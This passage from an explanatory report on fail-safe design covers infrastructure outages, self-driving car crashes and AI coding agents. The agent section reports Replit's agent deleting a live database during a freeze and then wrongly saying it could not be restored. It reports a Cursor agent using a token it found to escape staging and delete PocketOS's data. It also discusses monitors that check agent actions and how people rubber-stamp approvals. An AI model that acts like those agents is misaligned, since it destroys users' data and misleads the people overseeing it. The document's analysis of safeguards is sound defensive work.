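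CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, waits after each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also tests every field with matching criteria other than a wildcard, and the program checks how many values it has before reading one.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks, had a similar gap. Its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers, and then gradually to everyone else, with automatic rollback. Changes to settings and data files, however, reached the whole network within seconds.

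On 18 November 2025, one of these files disrupted much of the network for about three hours. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots, and a database query rebuilt it every five minutes. A change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicates, which lengthened the list from about 60 entries to more than 200, the most the traffic software could accept. The newer version of that software did not handle the error and crashed, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people.

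Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, but this gave little protection because the next system sent the files it generated to the whole network at once. The gradual change also made the failure harder to diagnose. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network could fail or recover every few minutes, depending on whether the latest file was bad or good. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence.

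The second outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers released the protective change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that changes settings everywhere within seconds, using an emergency control that had worked safely before but had never been used on this type of rule. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

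By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended gradual release and automatic rollback to the settings and data files that control customer traffic. If software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, a behavior the company calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, the software either lets traffic through with reduced checks or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. For example, it makes sense to let visitors through without a bot score, but not without a password check.

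Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is credible, because the new safeguards address how both faults spread as well as the two bugs. But the safety work also requires changes to the system, and an outage in February 2026 began with one of them. The change was meant to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses, and replacing risky manual steps in that system was one of the safety programme's goals, according to Cloudflare (2026).

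### Urgent patches and the outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the American government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of attackers. The companies also said they had no evidence of either. Several of the outages involved updates or maintenance, but the faults differed.

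Even a very slow release of the network fix that led to Microsoft's outage would have looked successful, because the defect it introduced stayed dormant for about four months. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage affected 74 countries. Microsoft (2026) says the defect was triggered only when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers' gateways, and North America was at its busiest. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), capacity had fallen by 14 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of the affected gateway servers stopped responding. A test with simulated peak traffic and some servers removed would have had a better chance of finding the defect.

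The cause of the FAA's failure was less clear. On 13 November the agency kept aircraft on the ground nationwide for more than four hours, the closest thing air traffic control has to a safe state. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, 2026). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Officials were still looking for the root cause two days later (AP, *Transportation head vows to find 'root cause' of ground stop*, 2026).

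Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection to urgent patching. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, including some at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

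Waiting to install a patch is also dangerous, because once it is public, attackers can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this. The same month, a security company used AI to help find a bug in Java, a very common programming language, and American authorities urged organisations to install the fix.

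A company can often patch quickly and still release in stages. Suppose it has 10,000 vulnerable servers, attackers break into one unpatched server in 10,000 each hour, and the patch has a 2 per cent chance of crashing every server that installs it. Patching everything at once would crash either all 10,000 servers or none, with an average of 200. If the company patches 100 servers first and waits an hour, it can expect about two crashes and one break-in, assuming that a bad patch causes crashes within the hour. If it waits a week, it can expect about 165 break-ins, which are usually worse than crashes.

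If attackers are breaking into one server in 100 each hour, waiting even an hour would allow about 99 break-ins. A ten-minute wait would be more sensible, and may still be long enough to find out whether a patched server restarts.

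## Self-driving cars and the problem of choosing a safe state, 2016 to 2026

A self-driving car can misread the road while all its parts are working, and there may be no warning. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling along a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, controlling the steering and speed. A lorry turned across its path. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against the bright sky. The car went under the trailer without braking, and the driver died.

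The Tesla also had automatic emergency braking, but carmakers had designed such systems mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites more recent tests by the American Automobile Association, in which emergency braking gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

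### Why learned components are hard to make fail-safe

Self-driving cars recognise pedestrians, vehicles and signs through machine learning. Engineers give a program a huge number of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal values until the program's answers mostly match the labels. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explains that these examples are in effect the program's specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of road, weather and object.

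The program may also learn to rely on an irrelevant feature of its examples. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It could score well on similar photographs and still label a dog in the snow as a bear, without producing an error message. Engineers can calibrate a program's confidence scores so that 99 per cent of the objects it labels "pedestrian" with 99 per cent confidence are pedestrians. But this holds only in conditions like those in the calibration data, so the program can give a wrong label with high confidence when something unusual happens.

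A detector that recognises unfamiliar objects could make the car slow down, but the National Academies warn that these detectors are imperfect too, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If everyone in the training images is standing up, for example, the detector may not recognise a person lying in the road as unusual. Engineers also cannot fully test the detector before release, because they would need examples of things nobody has thought of.

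The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems can require failure rates below one in a billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap for cars, which examine the same object many times a second and can combine the results. But combining them may not help much when successive images are nearly the same, as with a white trailer against a white sky.

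### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches. One is to trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that engineers can check by conventional means. The other is to gain confidence in the learned part itself through careful training and testing.

A safety monitor works best when it doesn't have to recognise anything. For example, if learned software flies a drone, an ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position and take over when the drone reaches the edge of its permitted airspace, regardless of why the software flew it there.

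A self-driving car is harder to guard because software that checks whether a lane change is safe needs the positions of other vehicles, which usually come from machine-learned perception software. If the perception software misses a cyclist, neither the planning software nor the guard that checks it will account for the cyclist.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as each of these several more times, as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again. The software never correctly predicted her path, because it discarded her earlier movements whenever the classification changed.

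The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. To reduce false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

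The National Academies describe a method for assuring the safety of the learned part that begins with a catalogue of driving situations, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Engineers set a required accuracy for each situation, stricter where a mistake would do more harm, and collect enough training data to reach it. A separate team gathers its own test data and alters the backgrounds of images to expose cases where the system relies on the background, such as snow. Judging each situation separately keeps good results on easy roads from hiding bad ones in rare situations. However, the method depends on a complete catalogue. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

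Both seem necessary for cars. A guard without learned perception can do little more than brake for large obstacles, while one that uses it shares some of the weaknesses of the system it guards.

### When should the backup take over?

One architecture that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend has three layers. The main learned system drives. A second learned system, with its own perception software and perhaps its own sensors, looks for obstacles without having to identify them, and can make the car slow down or change lanes. The third layer is a conventionally engineered emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the emergency brake would register only an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The second system can make the car change lanes before that happens.

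Engineers can thoroughly check only the last layer, but it is crude, and someone has to decide how readily it should act. The table gives averages per million miles, assuming that the main system misses a dangerous obstacle once every 10,000 miles, every obstacle that all the layers miss causes a crash, and one in 1,000 false emergency stops causes a rear-end crash.

| Emergency brake | Obstacles missed by every layer | False stops | Total crashes |
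|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 99%, one false stop per 100 miles | 1 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Less sensitive: catches 90%, one false stop per 10,000 miles | 10 | 100 | 10.1 |
| Less sensitive, plus a second system that deals with nine obstacles in ten | 1 | 100 | 1.1 |

With these invented figures, adjusting the brake makes little difference because it replaces one kind of crash with another. Adding the middle layer helps much more. But the last row assumes that the layers fail independently, and fog or a strangely shaped load could make them all fail together, just as a shared fault can disable all of a reactor's measuring channels. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence. They also suggest fitting several backups and choosing between them by road type. For example, a car could use radar and hard braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and gentler speed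 control on a highway.

### The minimal risk condition

Once a backup system has taken over a car, it must bring the car to a safe state. SAE International, an engineering association whose definitions regulators widely use, calls this state the minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At SAE's Level 3 of automation, a person in the car must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis (robotaxis), the car must reach this condition by itself.

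After a failure, a self-driving car might stop in its lane, pull over to the side, or leave the road altogether. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but it may leave passengers in the path of fast traffic. Pulling over usually puts the car in a better place, but it requires steering and an accurate picture of the surroundings, either of which may have failed.

Stopping can also endanger people outside the car. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents reported by San Francisco in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. A stationary car that delays a fire engine may contribute to a death without hitting anything.

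### The Cruise collision and what the company reported

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but ran her over and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

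The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so it pulled the car over, as programmed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump because it clears the lane, but here the car had already stopped, and the safe state was to stay still. The engineers had made the choice of safe state depend on correct perception, so a perception error moved the car from a safer condition to a more dangerous one. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

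Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They are probably right, but engineers could have planned for the more general case where a car has hit something and cannot locate it. A rule that the car must not move after a collision until a person has checked around it would have covered this accident without anyone having to foresee it. The rule would also have left more cars blocking the road after trivial bumps.

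The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from several agencies, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

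Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive the officials at the meetings. The written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad connection does not explain their omissions.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In a criminal case, it also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These sums total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits cost far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

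### A whole fleet waiting for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding.

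Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that the cars' requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable safe action for one car that can't determine how to proceed. It worked badly when a power cut left hundreds of cars in that position at once, because they blocked the streets and all needed confirmation from the same few people. The overload was like those that internet services suffer, and a single cause affected the whole fleet, just as one software error shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

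Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car normally asks for help once every four hours, and an employee takes 30 seconds to answer. The company receives 250 requests an hour, which keep about two people busy. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, the company receives 6,000 requests an hour, which keep 50 people busy. With fewer staff than that, the queue grows for as long as the blackout lasts.

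Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue for human checks by relying more on the learned system, which is sensible only if the cars handle such junctions well. The fleet as a whole also needs a safe state. For example, the operator could stop sending cars into a blacked-out area and direct those already there to places where they can park.

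Choosing a safe state is easier for railways than for self-driving cars. A train driver who reaches an unlit signal stops, and the block system keeps other trains away. City streets have no such system, so a stopped car can obstruct everything behind it.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, it suspended freeway rides nationwide after its cars entered construction zones. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued a recall in June because cars had driven past closed ramps. Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

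Recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight further incidents in which cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public only six days later, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then extended the suspension to all its markets, though it continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

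Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a repair.

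In the meantime, Waymo is dealing with the closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. This rule resembles the drone's airspace limit because a car can follow it by checking its position on a map, without having to recognise traffic cones. The rule is crude but dependable, and it gives Waymo time to improve the learned part of the system.

It is difficult to tell whether such an improvement has worked. The construction-zone incidents resumed after Waymo took corrective steps in the spring. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA also opened an inquiry in November into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo had released a software update in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the cases occurred after the company reported that the fix was in place.

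### Safer than human drivers?

Waymo's best defence is its record on injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

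A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research group, independently supports the general result. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference much too large to be chance. The result may not apply equally everywhere, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to Austin, Texas, as an exception.

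The figures for deaths are much less informative. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so human drivers would average about three in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven that far without a fatal crash, the 95 per cent upper limit on their rate would be

3 ÷ 270,000,000 ≈ 11 per billion miles,

which is about the human rate. Distinguishing a car that is ten times safer from one that is only slightly safer would take far more driving.

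Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software. Many of the miles were therefore driven by versions that are no longer on the road. An update could make the cars better or worse, but the average would change slowly.

The incidents in closed freeway lanes caused no collisions, so a comparison of average crash rates also leaves them out, even though a car travelling at speed among road workers is plainly dangerous. California restricted Waymo's cars only where the same dangerous error kept recurring, and left them on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Keeping a safer-than-human car off the freeway could push its passengers into more dangerous ones, but that is a stronger argument against banning Waymo altogether than against this restriction.

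### What the federal crash reports can show

NHTSA collects its own data under the Standing General Order on crash reporting, which it issued in June 2021. The order applies to companies that make or operate driverless cars and to makers of cars with driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. They must report qualifying crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact.

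At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian. They reported minor crashes of driverless cars monthly. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days and exempted minor driverless crashes with damage below $1,000. It also stopped requiring reports of crashes of cars with driver assistance that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing.

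The longer deadline gives companies time to find out what happened, and five days is still quick enough for most defects. But the new thresholds make it harder to follow trends, because the number of reports can fall without any change in safety.

Like the confidential reports of pilots and hospital staff, these crash reports are better for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are. The order also lets the regulator punish concealment, as it did with Cruise.

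The reports are also a poor basis for ranking companies. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive, so a company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles looks worse than one with 10 crashes in a million, although its crash rate is a twentieth as high. Some cars automatically send crash data to their makers, while other makers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. Two companies may report the same crash, NHTSA does not verify every account, and companies can ask it to withhold details as business secrets. Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it publishes its mileage, but comparing that rate fairly with human drivers' is difficult because people often don't report minor crashes to the police.

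The order also covers only crashes, so a driverless car that speeds through a closed lane past a road crew without hitting anything does not have to appear in the federal data.

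## AI agents at work: limiting the damage of one wrong action, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent, like a self-driving car, can do the wrong thing while all its parts are working. It may also take a great many actions in one job. An agent repairing a company's website might read files, run commands, change settings and test the result, a hundred steps in all. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, whatever happened in the other steps. The chance of at least one such mistake is then

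1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

If a check stops nine in ten harmful mistakes, the chance of one getting through at each step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one getting through is then about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 39 per cent over 500.

These figures hold only if the check's misses are independent of the agent's errors. Suppose a fifth of the agent's mistakes come from ambiguous instructions that the check misreads in the same way. If the check stops none of those mistakes and nine in ten of the rest, the chance of harm over 100 steps is about 24 per cent. Anyone who leaves an agent running for hours should therefore expect some wrong actions to get through, and needs to limit the damage any one of them can do.

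### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and Replit's software did not enforce it. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so an agent with permission to experiment could erase real records.

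Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission, called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The claim of panic is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible human explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. If he had believed the agent, the data might have been lost permanently. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false answer.

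Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that users still could not enforce a freeze.

Replit's agent can no longer modify the live database directly, and for most apps it can only read a copy. However, when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies to the live database any changes the agent has made to the structure of the test database, such as deleting a column. The user has to approve these changes first, sees a warning if they could remove data, and can try them on a temporary copy. This protection requires a second database, adds steps before each release, and sometimes briefly interrupts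 service for the app's users.

### One request at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent working in a separate staging copy at PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings, deleted the company's live database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, draws on posts by the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent came from the coding company Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. When its login details did not work during a routine task, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

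The agent got out of the staging copy by using an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found on the user's machine (Abdelwahab, in the blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, said that PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains and that its cloud provider, Railway, had not warned that the token gave wider access. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, concedes that the company's process did not make it obvious which token to choose.

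Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions. When a person deleted a volume on its website, the deletion took effect 48 hours later, and the person could undo it until then. Software was increasingly acting for users, but the safeguard did not cover requests that programs sent directly to Railway's servers. Those deletions took effect immediately.

The same action also deleted the volume's backups, a common-cause failure. Railway kept other copies elsewhere in case of a disaster such as the loss of a data centre, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane. It now delays deletions by either route, and deletions of backups too.

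Companies do not always agree that an outage involving an AI agent is an AI failure. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon disputed parts of the report and, according to TechTarget, attributed one outage in December 2025 to "user error" in setting up access. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that badly set permissions allow. The Decoder adds that Amazon's tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, with no mandatory review by a colleague until after the incidents.

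### What the guardrails cost

| Guardrail | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | A token that can change web domains but not delete data | Someone must work out what each task needs, and work stalls if they allow too little |
| Separate practice data | Replit's two databases | A second copy to pay for and keep realistic |
| Delayed or reversible actions | Railway's 48-hour wait | Extra storage, and a wait when data really must go |
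| Human approval | A person confirms each command | Time, and attention that soon runs out |
| Spending and rate limits | At most 20 refunds a day of up to £50 each | Legitimate work stops at the limit |
| Automatic halt | The agent stops after several blocked actions | Unfinished jobs |

Minimal permissions are the most dependable of these, because they work even if nobody recognises an action as dangerous. They apply the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a program refuses any action that nobody has allowed. But an agent also has the permissions of every password and token it can find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. The agent at PocketOS found a token in much the same way. A sandbox can prevent this by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. However, someone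 has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Forty-eight hours is plenty for a live database, because customers will report its loss within minutes, but it may be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

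Spending limits cap losses without requiring anyone to judge whether a particular action is right. With the refund limits in the table, the most that can be lost in a day is £1,000. Rate limits would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage. Rate limits can also cause silent failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead, and the customer may never know that anything went wrong.

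Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which another model checks risky actions before they run. If the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user, or shuts down if there is no user to ask. Whether stopping is a safe state depends on the job. An agent that stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system may leave them in a worse state than if it had continued. It is safer to prepare all the changes first and apply them together, as Railway's website lets users do.

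### People who approve nearly everything

Asking a person to approve each risky action is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people get used to agreeing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

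Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. But neither point easily explains such a large difference.

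The commands that the automated check missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's. Using both the check and people's refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Planted commands may also be easier to catch than an agent's real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. A miss rate of 17 per cent would raise the 10 per cent in the opening example to about 16. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request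 to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

The full check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Its first stage alone missed fewer real cases (6.6 per cent) but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. That many interruptions would tempt people to switch the check off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission requests disabled.

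Asking people less often, about decisions they can judge, probably works better. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, although people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A developer who has to approve hundreds of commands a day is close to that position. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

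### Why teams of agents were less careful

Another possible safeguard is to have several agents work together and check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so to catch 95 per cent of cases even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 across all 100. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to give up.

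The teams of agents sacrificed more safety than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A small gap on one task therefore did not guarantee a small gap on the other, and more capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

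Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program from end to end, to discover that it would miss patients, or to try to fix it after discovering this. Each programmer kept to its own part, rather like the crew of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, none of whom checked that the bow doors were shut.

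A statistical analysis suggests that failing to attempt a fix mattered more than failing to discover the harm. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program and discovered the harm reduced the difference to 17 points, and adjusting for whether any agent had attempted a fix reduced it to 4. The evidence is not conclusive, because another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour with access to the outcome of each run. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

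Neither group chats nor reviewers reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. The document alone barely affected how often agents tested the program or found harm, but it seems to have made their choices more cautious.

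The safety lead's authority conflicts with the principle of minimal permissions, because an agent that can repair any file can also damage it. Operators could limit the risk by granting that authority only inside a staging copy. The tests covered only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

### Noticing a failure and explaining it

Undoing an action or halting an agent depends on someone noticing a problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Monitors also had a higher false alarm rate in the AI services, at 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent, and the AI incidents took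 about 1.7 times as long to resolve.

One reason is that a generative AI service can fail without producing an error message, and a monitor that counts those messages will not detect the failure. In 14.5 per cent of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, the service returned an answer, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Faulty graphics chips, for instance, can make a model produce gibberish.

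Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. Most of the data also predate AI agents, which may be harder to monitor. For example, the request that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, and Railway's servers carried it out successfully. To catch it, a monitor would have had to recognise that deleting this volume made no sense for the task.

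Once someone has noticed a failure, investigators need records to explain it. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds:

- Activity logs contain the agent's instructions, the information it received, any reasoning it wrote out, and its actions, with times.
- System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and the software around it, and what had recently changed.
- Tool records show what the agent could do with each tool, how it got access, and the state of the tool before and after.

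At PocketOS, the first kind would show how the agent found the token, and the third would show what the token allowed. The agent's apology is no substitute for either. Ezell and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes out while working does not always reflect what produced its actions.

Full logs can contain passwords, private messages and trade secrets, and they cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest putting edited extracts in incident reports and keeping the complete logs for investigators for a limited time, or longer if the agent does risky work such as handling money. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it kept nothing for some customers under agreements with them. Thirty days is long enough to start investigating a deletion that brings down a business the same afternoon, but it would be too short for a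 mistake that stays hidden for four months, as the defect behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026 did.

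## AI tests that reached real systems, 2026

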